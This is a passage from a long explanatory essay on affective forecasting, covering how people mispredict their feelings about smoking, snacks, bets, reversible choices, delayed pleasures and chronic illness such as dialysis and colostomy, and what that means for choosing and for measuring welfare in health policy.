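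Almost all first use of tobacco in the United States took place before people left high school, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Young People* (1994). Most future smokers therefore made their forecasts as teenagers. Loewenstein and colleagues cite that report for these figures on high school students:

| Smoking at school | Prediction for five years later | Five years later |
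|---|---|---|
| Less than one cigarette a day | 15% thought they might be smoking | 42% were smoking, including 28% who smoked daily |
| More than a pack a day | 68% thought they would be smoking | 80% were smoking at least half a pack a day |

The occasional smokers underestimated their risk as a group, but most of those who expected to stop may have been right. Out of every 100, 85 did not think they might be smoking in five years, and 42 of the 100 were smoking when that time came. Between 27 and 42 of the 85 were therefore wrong, depending on how many of the other 15 were smoking. That is roughly a third to a half of these forecasts, a high failure rate for something so harmful, but it doesn't mean that the typical occasional smoker was mistaken.

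If projection bias is the cause, people who aren't yet addicted should make a larger error than heavy smokers, because they have to imagine a craving that heavy smokers know well. The heavy smokers did make a smaller error, but they were still too optimistic, perhaps because they answered soon after a cigarette, when they felt no craving. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that overconfidence about self-control could also explain the heavy smokers' optimism and part of the occasional smokers' error.

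*Preventing Tobacco Use Among Young People* reports a survey that fits less well with the theory that people underestimate cravings they don't feel. In 1989, 39% of American smokers aged 12 to 18 believed they could stop whenever they wanted, compared with 11% of those who had never smoked. Under the theory, those who had never smoked should have been more confident. They may have learned from health warnings that stopping is hard, without having to imagine the craving. Young people who think stopping is easy may also be more likely to start.

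Many of the young smokers had already found that quitting wasn't easy. In the same survey, 64% had tried to stop, and 49% had tried within the past six months. In other surveys, about 40% of high school seniors who smoked daily said they had tried to stop and couldn't.

Day-to-day changes in craving could help explain why smokers try to quit so often and fail. A smoker who feels little craving one morning expects the coming weeks to be the same and throws away the packet. The craving returns, and the attempt fails. On a day of strong craving, the same smoker expects every day to be as bad and sees no point in trying. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people make both errors, and heroin patients seem to have made them, since they valued a future dose more highly when they were craving one. But the surveys of smokers recorded only whether people had tried to stop, not how strong their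 craving was when they decided to try.

### Planning too much variety, or too little

Some bad plans come from people expecting their tastes to change more than they do. In a study by Simonson, students picked a wider variety of snacks when they chose for three weekly classes in advance than when they chose each snack on the day, a pattern known as diversification bias.

Choosing variety can be reasonable. A student might want to try something new, or be unsure what they will like in two weeks and spread the risk. Loewenstein and Schkade report that Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment, ruled out several other explanations and found that students who had chosen in advance came to regret switching snacks for the second and third weeks. This suggests they had mispredicted their tastes.

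Impatience and weak self-control don't explain this well. Students who choose for later classes have to wait whatever they pick, and greed would give them no reason to choose three different snacks. Projection bias doesn't explain it either, since it causes no error when tastes are the same on both occasions. Suppose a student would enjoy a favourite snack at 8 out of 10 today, and again at 8 next week, when the boredom has worn off. A student who expects to still be bored, and so predicts only 5, will pick a second-best snack worth 6 and lose two points of enjoyment.

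Projection bias predicts the opposite mistake when people consume the same thing without a break. Hungry diners underestimate how soon they will be full, so they order too much, and all-you-can-eat restaurants profit from this error. Loewenstein and colleagues think people plan overly long holidays for the same reason, expecting the ninth day on the beach to be nearly as good as the first. Busy professionals may likewise look forward to a retirement of nothing but reading and travel.

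Loewenstein and colleagues suggest holidays and retirement as plausible applications but give no measurements for either. If they are right, people underestimate how bored they will get when they plan nine days in a row on a beach, and overestimate it when they plan three snacks a week apart. A traveller could make both mistakes about the same resort by booking too long a stay this year and ruling out a return next year.

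## Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

A traveller who wrongly expects to be bored at a familiar resort loses nothing by the mistake if they had already promised to spend the summer with their parents. A forecast error can lead to a worse choice only if the forecast influences the choice, and people often have other reasons for what they do. We can say that a traveller picks the coast over staying at home if

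w × (predicted utility of coast − predicted utility of home) + (other reasons for the coast − other reasons for home) > 0

Here w is the weight the traveller gives to expected happiness. For someone who goes to the coast every August out of habit, w is zero, so no forecast can change the booking. Suppose instead that w is 1, the traveller expects to rate the coast 6 and home 8, and a promise to the children adds 3 points in favour of the coast. The traveller goes, because (6 − 8) + 3 is greater than zero. Overrating the coast would not change this choice, and underrating it would do so only if the error were larger than one point.

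The studies of coats and cars used purchases to infer how buyers expected to feel. To test whether forecasts guide choices, researchers need to measure both, preferably in the same people.

### Bets that people turn down

Most people refuse a 50-50 bet unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose, a reluctance called loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues pooled 607 estimates of its strength from 150 articles and found that people weight losses, on average, between 1.8 and 2.1 times as heavily as equal gains. Someone who weights losses twice as heavily gives a $3 loss as much weight as a $6 gain, so they would refuse a coin toss that wins $5 or loses $3, even though it pays $1 on average.

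Refusing an even chance of winning $5 or losing $3 makes sense if the loss would hurt more than the win would please. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*. They gave 51 students $5 each, then tossed a coin to decide whether they won another $5 or lost $3. Before the toss, the students predicted how they would feel immediately after each result and ten minutes later. They expected the loss to affect their mood more than the win. Those who lost felt considerably better than predicted at both times, while those who won felt about as happy as predicted.

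The last 27 students also predicted what they would be thinking about ten minutes after the toss. Among the 12 who lost, about 63% had expected to think about their disappointment, but only 29% did. About 42% had expected to think about the $2 they had still gained overall, and 75% did. This fits immune neglect, since the students did not foresee how easily they would console themselves.

Kermer and colleagues offered 21 other people similar bets to check that people would normally refuse the bet. Sixteen would not risk $3 to win $5, and on average the group would risk only $1.86. But these 21 people made no forecasts, and the students who made forecasts all took the bet. The study therefore can't show that the people who most overestimated the pain of losing were the ones who would refuse.

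The students were also gambling with money they had just received, so anyone who lost could think that they were still $2 ahead. Kermer and colleagues reply that people quickly come to see such money as their own, and that the students failed to foresee how much the thought of still being ahead would comfort them. They accept that losing $7,500 may really hurt more than winning $10,000 pleases, but think people would still overestimate the pain.

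In another experiment in the same paper, people played a card-guessing game rigged so that they finished either $4 ahead or $4 behind. Other people watched a computer play and predicted how they would have felt if they had been playing. They expected losing to have a larger effect than winning, at least for the first minute and a half. But the players who won were no happier than those who lost. With only 25 players, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its result is consistent with that of the coin toss.

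Later research supports the finding about experienced feelings. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) cite the Kermer study and a 2014 study by Rutledge and colleagues as evidence that people's happiness after wins and losses is unrelated to how loss averse their choices are. It is less clear that a wrong forecast causes loss aversion.

Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, measured forecasts, feelings and choices in the same 56 people. Participants rated how happy they expected to be, or actually were, after winning or losing amounts from £0.20 to £12. In a separate task, they made about 300 choices between a 50-50 gamble and a sure amount. This formula described their feelings best:

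change in feeling after winning £x = βx^ρ

change in feeling after losing £x = −βx^ρ

On average, β was 0.86 and ρ was 0.51 for expected feelings, and 0.82 and 0.43 for experienced ones. Because ρ is less than 1, winning £10 feels less than twice as good as winning £5. With these averages, people would expect winning £10 to raise their rating by about 2.8 points, but the actual rise would be only about 2.2. For £1, the expected and actual rises are almost equal, so the impact bias grew with the amount at stake.

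Since the same β and ρ fitted wins and losses, participants neither felt losses more strongly than equal gains nor expected to. Yet their choices were loss averse. Charpentier and colleagues explained this by people giving more weight to the expected feeling of a loss when choosing. For a gamble that either wins £10 or loses £6, the expected feelings are about +2.8 and −2.1. Someone would usually accept the gamble if they weighted these feelings equally, but refuse it if they gave the loss more than about 1.3 times the weight of the gain.

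Two more studies by Charpentier and colleagues gave the same result, including one in which people rated a gain and a loss in the same trial. So Kermer and colleagues' explanation doesn't seem to cover all loss aversion. The results may differ because Charpentier's participants won and lost many times in one session. Kermer and colleagues had suggested that repeated losses might teach people to expect less pain. If so, people were still loss averse even though their forecasts had improved.

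A model based on participants' reported feelings nevertheless predicted their choices about the gambles better than models based on the amounts of money, even models that allowed for each person's attitude to risk and loss. This does not show that changing a person's forecast would change what they choose.

Jäger and Rüsseler (2025), in *Time matters*, distinguished three kinds of feeling: how people felt when they saw a gamble, how they expected to feel just after the result, and how they expected to feel at the end of the experiment. In their first experiment, 35 students could win more points overall by accepting some losses. In the second, participants had to pass up immediate gains to do better overall. All three helped predict whether people gambled. How people expected to feel just after the result mattered more when they had to accept losses, and how they expected to feel at the end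 mattered more when they had to pass up gains. However, the students rated their feelings immediately before choosing, which may have made them rely on those feelings more than usual.

### Keeping the option to change

Many shoppers pay more at a shop that accepts returns, because they want to be able to change their minds. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) argued in *Decisions and Revisions* that this freedom can make people less satisfied with what they choose. Someone who can't return a cramped sports car may come to enjoy how snug it is, while someone who can return it keeps asking whether it is too small.

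They first tested this in a photography course at Harvard. Each student printed two photographs and gave one up. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, and others had to make a final choice. Students who only made forecasts did not expect the chance to swap to affect how much they would like the print they kept. But students who made a final choice came to prefer their print more strongly than those who could swap did. The difference remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had ended, although by then it was only marginally significant.

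The comparison included only 25 students, and those making a final choice may have chosen more carefully. To rule out this difference in care, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and then chose between their third and fourth favourites. After they had chosen, the experimenter told half of them that the choice was final and the other half that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month.

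Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students with a final choice ranked their poster 0.71 places higher on average, while the 15 who could exchange it ranked it 0.07 places lower. The remaining students, who predicted their later rankings, expected no difference. The effect was barely statistically significant, and how someone ranks a poster reflects only a small part of how happy they are.

When another 89 students read a description of the poster experiment, about 66% said they would rather take part in the version that let them change their minds. This is puzzling if people choose what they expect to make them happiest, since the earlier forecasters expected to like the poster equally in both versions. But people can value the freedom to exchange a poster for other reasons. They might discover that it doesn't fit on the wall, or they might enjoy knowing that they have a choice. Gilbert and Ebert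 acknowledge both kinds of benefit.

The forecasters overlooked a drawback of keeping their options open, and some people might have preferred a final choice if they had forecast correctly. The experiments can't show how many, because the students who stated a preference had not made forecasts. Researchers could test this by telling some people about the drawback before they choose which version to join.

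*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a review by other researchers, also concludes that reversible decisions leave people less satisfied and more regretful than final ones. *Keeping one's options open* reports two experiments on why this happens. In one, thoughts related to the decision came to mind more easily while people could still change it. In the other, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory available and felt more regret, and the reduced working memory statistically accounted for the extra regret. It seems they were still partly occupied with the decision.

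### Choosing what seems less enjoyable

People sometimes choose one option even though they expect another to make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues surveyed people, asking both questions about the same pairs of options. One pair was a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but had awkward hours and allowed only six hours of sleep.

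Roughly four-fifths of the time, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. When their answers differed about a job with a higher salary and one that allowed more sleep, they tended to choose the salary despite expecting to be happier with more sleep. Careless answers would produce some disagreement, but the disagreement would not consistently favour money.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked how the options would affect other things, including people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status. These four helped to explain the choices even after the researchers controlled for expected happiness. Someone might take the better-paid job to give their children a better start in life, knowing that it will leave them tired and irritable. Their forecast is correct, and their choice is a mistake only if their own happiness is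 all that matters. A patient's willingness to give up years of life for a cure may also reflect goals other than feeling better.

These choices were hypothetical, and people may misjudge what they would do if someone offered them $140,000. Benjamin and colleagues therefore looked at real choices in a 2014 study of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training posts they wanted. The students also ranked the posts by how happy they expected to be in each, and described features such as prestige. The two rankings implied different tradeoffs between these features. The students' choices were closer to their ratings of expected life satisfaction than to their ratings of expected happiness. So the disagreement between choices and expected happiness in such studies may depend partly on whether researchers ask about feelings or about life as a whole.

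The medical students had to submit official rankings, so careless answers about imaginary jobs can't be the only cause of the disagreement. But the disagreement doesn't show which students chose well. A student might pick a prestigious hospital because a good career matters more to them than three happy years, or because they would be embarrassed to tell their classmates about a less prestigious one.

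### Good reasons and poor enjoyment

The psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed that people also ignore their forecasts when another option seems easier to justify. In his 1999 study, people considered a small, heart-shaped chocolate worth 50 cents and a large, cockroach-shaped one worth $2. About two-thirds chose the cockroach, although fewer than half expected to enjoy it more. Size and price are good reasons for choosing a chocolate, and people who chose for those reasons seem to have given less weight to how it would feel to eat something shaped like an insect.

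Hsee and colleagues later called this tendency lay rationalism: choosing what seems rational instead of what one expects to enjoy. People favour features that sound objective, as well as monetary value. In one study, the researchers asked people to compare a more powerful stereo with one that had a richer sound. When power was described in watts, it counted for more in people's choices than in their predictions of enjoyment. When the richness of the sound was instead described as an objective figure, richness counted for more in choices than in predictions.

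People can also pursue points or money without considering what these will buy. In one experiment, Hsee and colleagues offered people a choice between a six-minute task for 60 points and a seven-minute task for 100. People could exchange 60 points only for vanilla ice cream and 100 only for pistachio. Most chose the longer task, although most preferred vanilla. When the researchers offered the same tasks and ice creams without mentioning points, most people chose the shorter task.

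The ice cream experiment is more convincing than the chocolate experiment because a larger chocolate has benefits other than its taste. A person could share it, or might think it wasteful to take a 50-cent chocolate over a $2 one. It is much harder to explain why someone would work longer for an ice cream they like less, unless they hadn't thought about the exchange.

Money may similarly influence working life, since it is easier to count than time with friends. This could help explain why people work so hard for a high income, even though visitors in Loewenstein's airport survey ranked it last of the four main sources of happiness.

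But Loewenstein and Schkade saw a problem with the survey. How important something is depends on how much of it a person might gain or lose. A parent may consider family life far more important than income and still be right to work an extra Saturday, if one Saturday will barely affect the family and the money will pay for a holiday together. The survey also treated income as a separate source of happiness, although people want it partly for the sake of the other three, and did not record working hours. Benjamin and colleagues' question about the two jobs is a better test, because people compared a specific amount of pay with a specific amount of sleep.

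### Choices without a forecast

People often decide by rules, habits or gut feelings, without explicitly predicting how they will feel. A vegetarian might rule out steak without considering how much they would enjoy it, and a commuter might buy the same coffee every morning without comparing it with tea. Loewenstein and Schkade began with March's premise that every decision involves such a prediction, but ended by questioning it.

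Loewenstein and Schkade suggest that people may be surprised by experiences most often because they made no forecast. A commuter might like tea better than their usual drink, for example, but never have considered it. Studies of forecasting can miss this mistake because asking people how much they would enjoy tea makes them think about it.

Rules and habits can also reflect earlier forecasts or experience. Someone who once felt ill after a large lunch may eat lightly every day without remembering why. A gut feeling may not be separate from what a person expects, either. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily arousal can guide people's decisions without conscious thought. But Jäger and Rüsseler point out that in some studies, people could describe how a gambling task worked at about the same time as their bodies began to respond to the risky options.

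When people decide whether to repeat an experience, their memory of it may matter more than their prediction of how much they will enjoy it. This seemed to be true of the students in Wirtz and colleagues' study of spring break. A student may return to the same beach because they remember it fondly, without considering how much they will enjoy it next time.

If a person doesn't consult a forecast, correcting it won't improve their choice. Still, Loewenstein and Schkade suspect that people would often choose better if they explicitly predicted what they would like. The commuter loses little by thinking about tea once. Someone who followed their parents into law without asking whether they would enjoy it has much more to gain from a forecast, even an imprecise one.

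### Which part of the forecast counts?

When people do use a forecast, they have to decide how much weight to give to the strength of a feeling and how much to its frequency. One job might make someone intensely proud once a month, while another might make them mildly contented most days. Lench and colleagues had found that people predict the strength of a feeling better than its frequency. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, Carlson, Levine and Lench (2023) asked whether people also rely more on strength when they make decisions.

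Carlson and colleagues' first study followed 178 medical students in California who were waiting to learn which hospital would train them. A few days after submitting their choices, the students rated how much they had relied on predictions of how strongly, how often and for how long they would feel happy or unhappy. They reported relying most on strength. So did people asked how they had decided which universities to apply to and which presidential candidate to vote for. In a fourth study, people considered whether to travel as Covid-19 rates declined, and again gave most weight to strength.

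The medical students and the voters also predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately than their frequency or duration. Carlson and colleagues see this as evidence that forecasts are useful for decisions despite their errors. But a person can predict one feature accurately and still give it too much weight. Suppose a prestigious post would bring happiness of 9 out of 10 for one hour a day, and another would bring 6 for four hours, with neutral feelings for the rest of the day. The areas under Edgeworth's curve are 9 and 24, so someone who compared only the peaks would choose the post that brings less happiness.

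Carlson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people's satisfaction with their lives depends more on how often they feel happy than on how strongly. Relying on the strength of expected feelings is therefore more worrying when choosing a job or a university than when deciding whether to see a film. But strong feelings can show people what they care about. A student who expects to be miserable if they can't become a surgeon may be learning something about their goals, even if the misery would soon pass.

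All four studies relied on what people said about their own decisions, and Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that people have limited insight into how they decide. In three of the studies, people described a decision they had already made and may have reconstructed their reasons afterwards. In the travel question, people avoided that problem by saying how they would decide, but they may not decide that way. Someone who says they relied on a predicted feeling may also have chosen first and predicted the feeling later.

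### The pleasure and dread of waiting

A forecast can affect a person's happiness even when it doesn't influence a choice. A traveller who books a holiday in January can enjoy thinking about it until August, and a patient with a dental appointment on Friday may worry all week. Loewenstein added these feelings to the economic theory of choice over time in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987). The usual theory assumes that people want good things as soon as possible and bad things as late as possible.

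Loewenstein asked a small group of students how much they would pay for various outcomes after various delays. They would pay more for a kiss from a film star of their choice in three days than for one immediately. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock in a year than an immediate one. Both answers make sense if people count the pleasure of looking forward to the kiss and the dread of waiting for the shock.

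A simplified version of Loewenstein's model shows why a short wait can be best. Suppose a kiss is worth u when it happens, and the person has to wait T days. Its total value today is

V = ue^(−rT) + αu(e^(−rT) − e^(−δT))/(δ − r)

The first term is the value of the kiss itself, which falls with delay at the rate r because people care less about later feelings. The second term is the pleasure of looking forward to the kiss, where α is how strongly the person savours it just before it happens and δ is how quickly that pleasure weakens when the kiss is further away. A short delay raises the total if α is greater than r.

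With the invented values u = 10, r = 0.05, α = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, a kiss is worth 10 if it is immediate, 12.9 if it is three days away, 10.1 if it is ten days away and 3.7 if it is thirty days away. If u is −10, as it might be for a shock, these values become negative, so the person would rather have the shock now than in three days, but would rather put it off for a month than have it now. The students in Loewenstein's study, however, wanted to avoid a distant shock more than an immediate one. To match their answers, dread would have to stay strong over long waits and people would have to care a good deal about distant feelings.

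The pleasure of waiting depends on what a person expects, which may be wrong. Suppose someone expects 10 points of enjoyment from a dinner in three days but will get only 7. With the same α, δ and r, they get about 4.3 points from looking forward to it, compared with 3.0 if they had forecast correctly. Their optimism leaves them better off unless the disappointment reduces their happiness by more than the 1.3 points they gained.

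Loewenstein and Schkade note that people naturally compare how they feel with how they expected to feel, so disappointment can easily outweigh the gain from high expectations. One of them often told the family to expect a delicious meal, and came to regret doing so. A pessimist may be pleasantly surprised, but has to live with low expectations first.

If Kent's dental patients would have kept their appointments anyway, overestimating the pain did not make them choose badly. It may still have caused them a lot of worry, which could easily be worse than the pain for someone whose treatment is mild and whose appointment is weeks away.

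## When patients' feelings and choices disagree, which should count?

Many people dread kidney failure and seem to expect it to feel worse than it does. Most patients whose kidneys fail need haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance in which healthy people rated life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. The gap is smaller for colostomies. According to *Decision-making strategies*, people without a colostomy rated life with one at 0.80, and patients rated it at 0.92.

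Health services use numbers like these to decide which treatments to pay for. Economists multiply the years a treatment provides by the quality of those years to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. If dialysis keeps someone alive for ten years, it provides 3.9 QALYs by the healthy people's rating and 5.6 by the patients'. A cure that gave the person perfect health for those ten years would add 6.1 QALYs by the healthy people's rating and 4.4 by the patients'. So keeping people alive on dialysis looks more worthwhile by the patients' rating, and curing them looks less worthwhile. As Kahneman noted, Britain and most other places ask the public for these ratings.

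Healthy people and patients might disagree just because they are different people. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) avoided this problem by following patients waiting for a kidney transplant. The patients predicted their quality of life a year later, with and without a transplant, and then reported it after that year. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, those who got a kidney had predicted a higher quality of life than they reported, and those who didn't had predicted a lower one. The second error is striking because these patients already knew what living with kidney disease was like. They may have imagined the disappointment of not getting a kidney and overlooked how ordinary most of the year would be.

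### A week of moods

A rating of quality of life is a general judgement, which may differ from how patients feel from day to day. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) compared the daily moods of 49 dialysis patients with those of 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times during the day, and each time they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

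At the end of the week, the healthy people read a description of life on dialysis and estimated what their mood would be if they had lived that way for a year or more. The patients estimated what theirs would be if they had never had kidney trouble.

| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Reported during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Expected on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Expected if never ill | 1.16 | – |

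The healthy people were in a slightly better mood than the patients, but the difference of 0.13 points could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough that a true difference of much more than 0.3 points is unlikely. The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.2 points, which would leave them feeling somewhat bad on average, but the patients felt fairly good.

The patients also overestimated how much happier they would be if they had never been ill. Healthy people's moods were not nearly as good as the patients imagined. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have pictured the joy of getting well instead of the ordinary life that would follow.

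Only 35% of the invited patients took part, and those who felt worst may have been the most likely to refuse. But many who didn't take part answered a short questionnaire, and they rated their usual mood about the same (0.74) as participants did. Some who didn't answer it said they were too tired, so the study could still have missed some of the most exhausted patients.

### Brave faces and different scales

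Patients might say they are happier than they are, perhaps to reassure the people who look after them. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a test of this in which researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported being equally satisfied.

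The introduction did affect how people answered. Satisfaction with health and satisfaction with life were more closely related in the group that thought the clinic was calling, presumably because the call reminded them of their illness. So patients don't seem to exaggerate their happiness just for their doctors, though the test can't rule out that they exaggerate it to everybody.

Patients could also look happier than they are if illness changes how they use the rating scale, which is called scale recalibration. To check for this, Ubel's team asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. Recalibration should have made patients' ratings of these circumstances differ from the others' ratings. The ratings didn't differ, although patients rated life with their own disease higher than healthy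 people did.

Patients also ranked their own disease as less severe compared with the other circumstances. This is strong evidence against recalibration, because stretching or shifting a scale changes the numbers but not the order. Loewenstein and colleagues add that when Baron and others defined the points on a scale more precisely, the gap between patients and healthy people grew. But recalibration happens in other comparisons. Older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do, so they report less decline than they otherwise would.

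Patients may also interpret "quality of life" in their own way. *A Matter of Taste?* argues that people living with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, answer such questions by describing the good things they still experience. They treat their disabilities as facts of life and don't compare their lives with how they lived before. A high rating could therefore leave out a serious loss. This is less of a problem for Riis and colleagues' study, because its patients rated their mood at the moment.

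### The limits of adaptation

None of this shows that people adapt fully to every disability. The accident victims Brickman and his co-authors interviewed were clearly less happy than the comparison group, and Loewenstein and Ubel accept that adaptation is "neither universal nor complete". The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* points out that most studies measure happiness only after the disability begins. If someone's happiness rises from 4 to 6 in the two years after an accident, such a study will record the improvement but can't show whether it was 6 or 8 before the accident.

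People who have recently become disabled can even overestimate how much they will adapt. Peeters, Smith and colleagues followed people with new disabilities in two studies. The patients expected to improve significantly on all three aspects of wellbeing measured, but reported little improvement.

This can be true even though healthy people underestimate adaptation, because the two groups were forecasting different things. Healthy people asked about dialysis have to guess how good life as a patient is, while newly disabled people already know how they feel and have to guess how much better they will feel later. Both errors would occur if most adaptation happens early, or if disability never feels as bad as healthy people imagine. If a hospital told every new patient that things would soon get much better, it would be correcting an underestimate that many of them don't make.

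### Trading time for a cure

Colostomy patients may feel about as good as other people, but Loewenstein and Ubel report that they would give up a lot for a cure. Researchers asked patients to imagine having ten years (120 months) to live, and to say how many of those months they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months.

This question is a time tradeoff. If a person thinks x months in full health are as good as t months with a condition, then

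value of life with the condition = x / t

A patient who would give up 18 months is choosing 102 healthy months over 120 with a colostomy, so the value of life with a colostomy is 102/120 = 0.85. Many dialysis patients in an earlier study would have given up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys, which implies a value below 0.5 for life on dialysis.

Another measure, the standard gamble, uses risk instead of time. The patient chooses between living with the condition and having a treatment that either cures them or kills them. The researcher varies the risk until the patient finds the two options equally good, and then

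value of life with the condition = chance of a cure at that point

A patient who would accept a 10% risk of death but no more values life with the condition at 0.90.

Both methods measure decision utility, and the answers depend on more than how the condition feels. A parent might refuse to give up a single month of life, however miserable the condition, because their young children need them. Someone who doesn't want to live to 90 may readily trade away the final years. In the standard gamble, a cautious person will accept less risk than a bold one even if both dislike the condition equally.

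Former patients seem even more averse to colostomies than current patients. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy about as low as the public did, and much lower than current patients did. Kahneman says the former patients' answers implied a loss twice as large as the current patients' answers did, although the average moods of all three groups hardly differed.

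Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients misremembered how they had felt and relied instead on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. But some of them may have felt worse than the current patients did. Their colostomies were reversible, and in the earlier research on hope and adaptation, patients with reversible colostomies were less satisfied than those with permanent ones. The low value former patients placed on life with a colostomy could therefore partly reflect an accurate memory.

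### An exercise that changed ratings but not tradeoffs

Loewenstein and Ubel think people would give up time for a cure because they value health for reasons other than how they feel. Their main evidence comes from the adaptation exercise that Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein had used to raise healthy people's ratings of life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg. Participants recalled good and bad events from their own past and considered whether their feelings had weakened over time, and whether the events had affected them less in the long run than they would have predicted.

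Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008), in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, then tested whether the exercise would affect what people were willing to sacrifice. They recruited 1,117 Americans and randomly decided who would do the exercise and who would answer time tradeoffs or standard gambles. An earlier conference abstract by Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2005) gives the average values for the four conditions:

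| Condition | Average value |
|---|---|
| Paraplegia | 0.73 |
| Colostomy | 0.74 |
| Severe pain | 0.79 |
| Amputation below the knee | 0.84 |

The exercise did not significantly change these values. Damschroder and colleagues speculate that it changes what people think a disability would feel like without changing what they would give up to avoid it. If so, people who accept that they would be fairly happy with paraplegia would still sacrifice years of life to avoid it.

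But the rise in ratings comes from an earlier study with different participants, so we can't be sure the exercise changed the later participants' forecasts. Those who expected a condition to become less upsetting over time also placed a higher value on living with it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that expected feelings do matter to what people would trade.

Two other studies make the puzzle less clear-cut. In one, *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2005), 359 people answered person tradeoffs, which ask how many people with a condition a programme would have to save to be as worthwhile as saving a given number of healthy people. The adaptation exercise did raise the value they placed on lives with paraplegia. People may have judged others' lives by how good those lives would feel, but their own by what they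 would lose.

The other study, *Sick but satisfied*, asked people to choose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. More people chose the longer life when the description said that the person in poor health was highly satisfied with their life or health. This is a more direct test than the exercise because it tells people what the condition would be like instead of relying on them to work it out. Satisfaction isn't the same as mood, but the result makes it hard to argue that such choices don't depend on how people expect to feel about their lives.

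Patients' tradeoffs may contain forecast errors too. Riis and colleagues' patients overestimated how happy they would be if they had never been ill. According to Kahneman, colostomy patients also remembered being happier before the operation than healthy people actually are. Someone who thinks a cure would make them as happy as they wrongly remember being may give up 18 months of life for it. Researchers could separate this error from a desire for health itself by telling some patients how healthy people feel and then repeating the time tradeoff.

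### Why neither choice nor feeling is enough

Loewenstein and Ubel use the puzzle to argue about the right standard of welfare, the measure of whether people are better or worse off. They begin by noting that governments and employers now try to steer people towards saving more or taking their medicine, and need some way to tell whether this helps.

Patients' choices alone can't settle the question, because they may rest on wrong forecasts. For example, someone with a bowel disease who overestimates how miserable a colostomy would make them may refuse an operation that would improve their life. If we judged by choice alone, any policy that led people to choose differently would count as harmful, even if it corrected a wrong forecast.

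Measuring welfare by experienced utility can reveal such mistakes, but Loewenstein and Ubel object that it gives too little weight to losses that people adapt to. If people with paraplegia feel nearly as good as everyone else, an increase in spinal injuries would barely lower measured welfare, and a government that counted only feelings might spend too little on preventing these injuries.

The tests of brave faces and rating scales suggest that patients really do adapt. If so, better measurement wouldn't answer this objection. Loewenstein and Ubel therefore conclude that some things matter to people apart from their effect on mood. Illness takes away what the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum call capabilities, or real opportunities to do and be various things. A woman who can no longer climb stairs has lost a capability even if she is cheerful and had no plans to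 climb any. People also want their lives to have meaning. Sigmund Freud, in severe pain from illness, refused anything stronger than aspirin because he preferred to "think in torment" rather than be unable to think clearly.

People seem to care about the shape of a life as well as the sum of its moments. Bryce, Loewenstein and others asked people to compare patients who spent their last 30 days in intensive care. One patient had a bad death, with pain, little control, no part in treatment decisions and poor support for the family. The others died under better conditions, and participants judged how much shorter those patients' lives could be and still seem as good as the first patient's. The median participant would give up more than seven months of life for a single improvement, such as taking part in treatment decisions.

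That answer is hard to justify by adding up moments. Suppose a month of healthy life is worth 1, and the improvement raises the final month's value to 1. For the improvement to be worth seven healthy months, the final month must have been worth −6 without it. Each day in intensive care would then have to be bad enough to cancel out six good days, merely because someone else was making the treatment decisions.

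This doesn't prove that a good death is worth so much, because the task directed people's attention to a single month and may have led them to exaggerate its importance. Participants in the cold-water experiment similarly gave too much weight to how the trial ended. Loewenstein and Ubel accept that valuing the story of one's life could be a "sentimental conceit", but ask who could show that maximising happiness is a better goal.

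People can also care about something without being better off for having it. A person might care deeply about the survival of whales, for example, without benefiting if whales survive. To show that feeling is an inadequate standard, Loewenstein and Ubel must show that capabilities, meaning and the shape of a life are good for people, not just wanted. This is fairly plausible for the ability to walk or think clearly. It is harder to judge for the last month of a life whose story is unfinished.

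### The case for counting feelings

Kahneman had argued for giving experienced utility a central place in public policy. He thought that healthy people who answer a time tradeoff question about blindness are mainly expressing how afraid they are of going blind, since they have no experience of blindness to report. The question also makes them prone to the focusing illusion.

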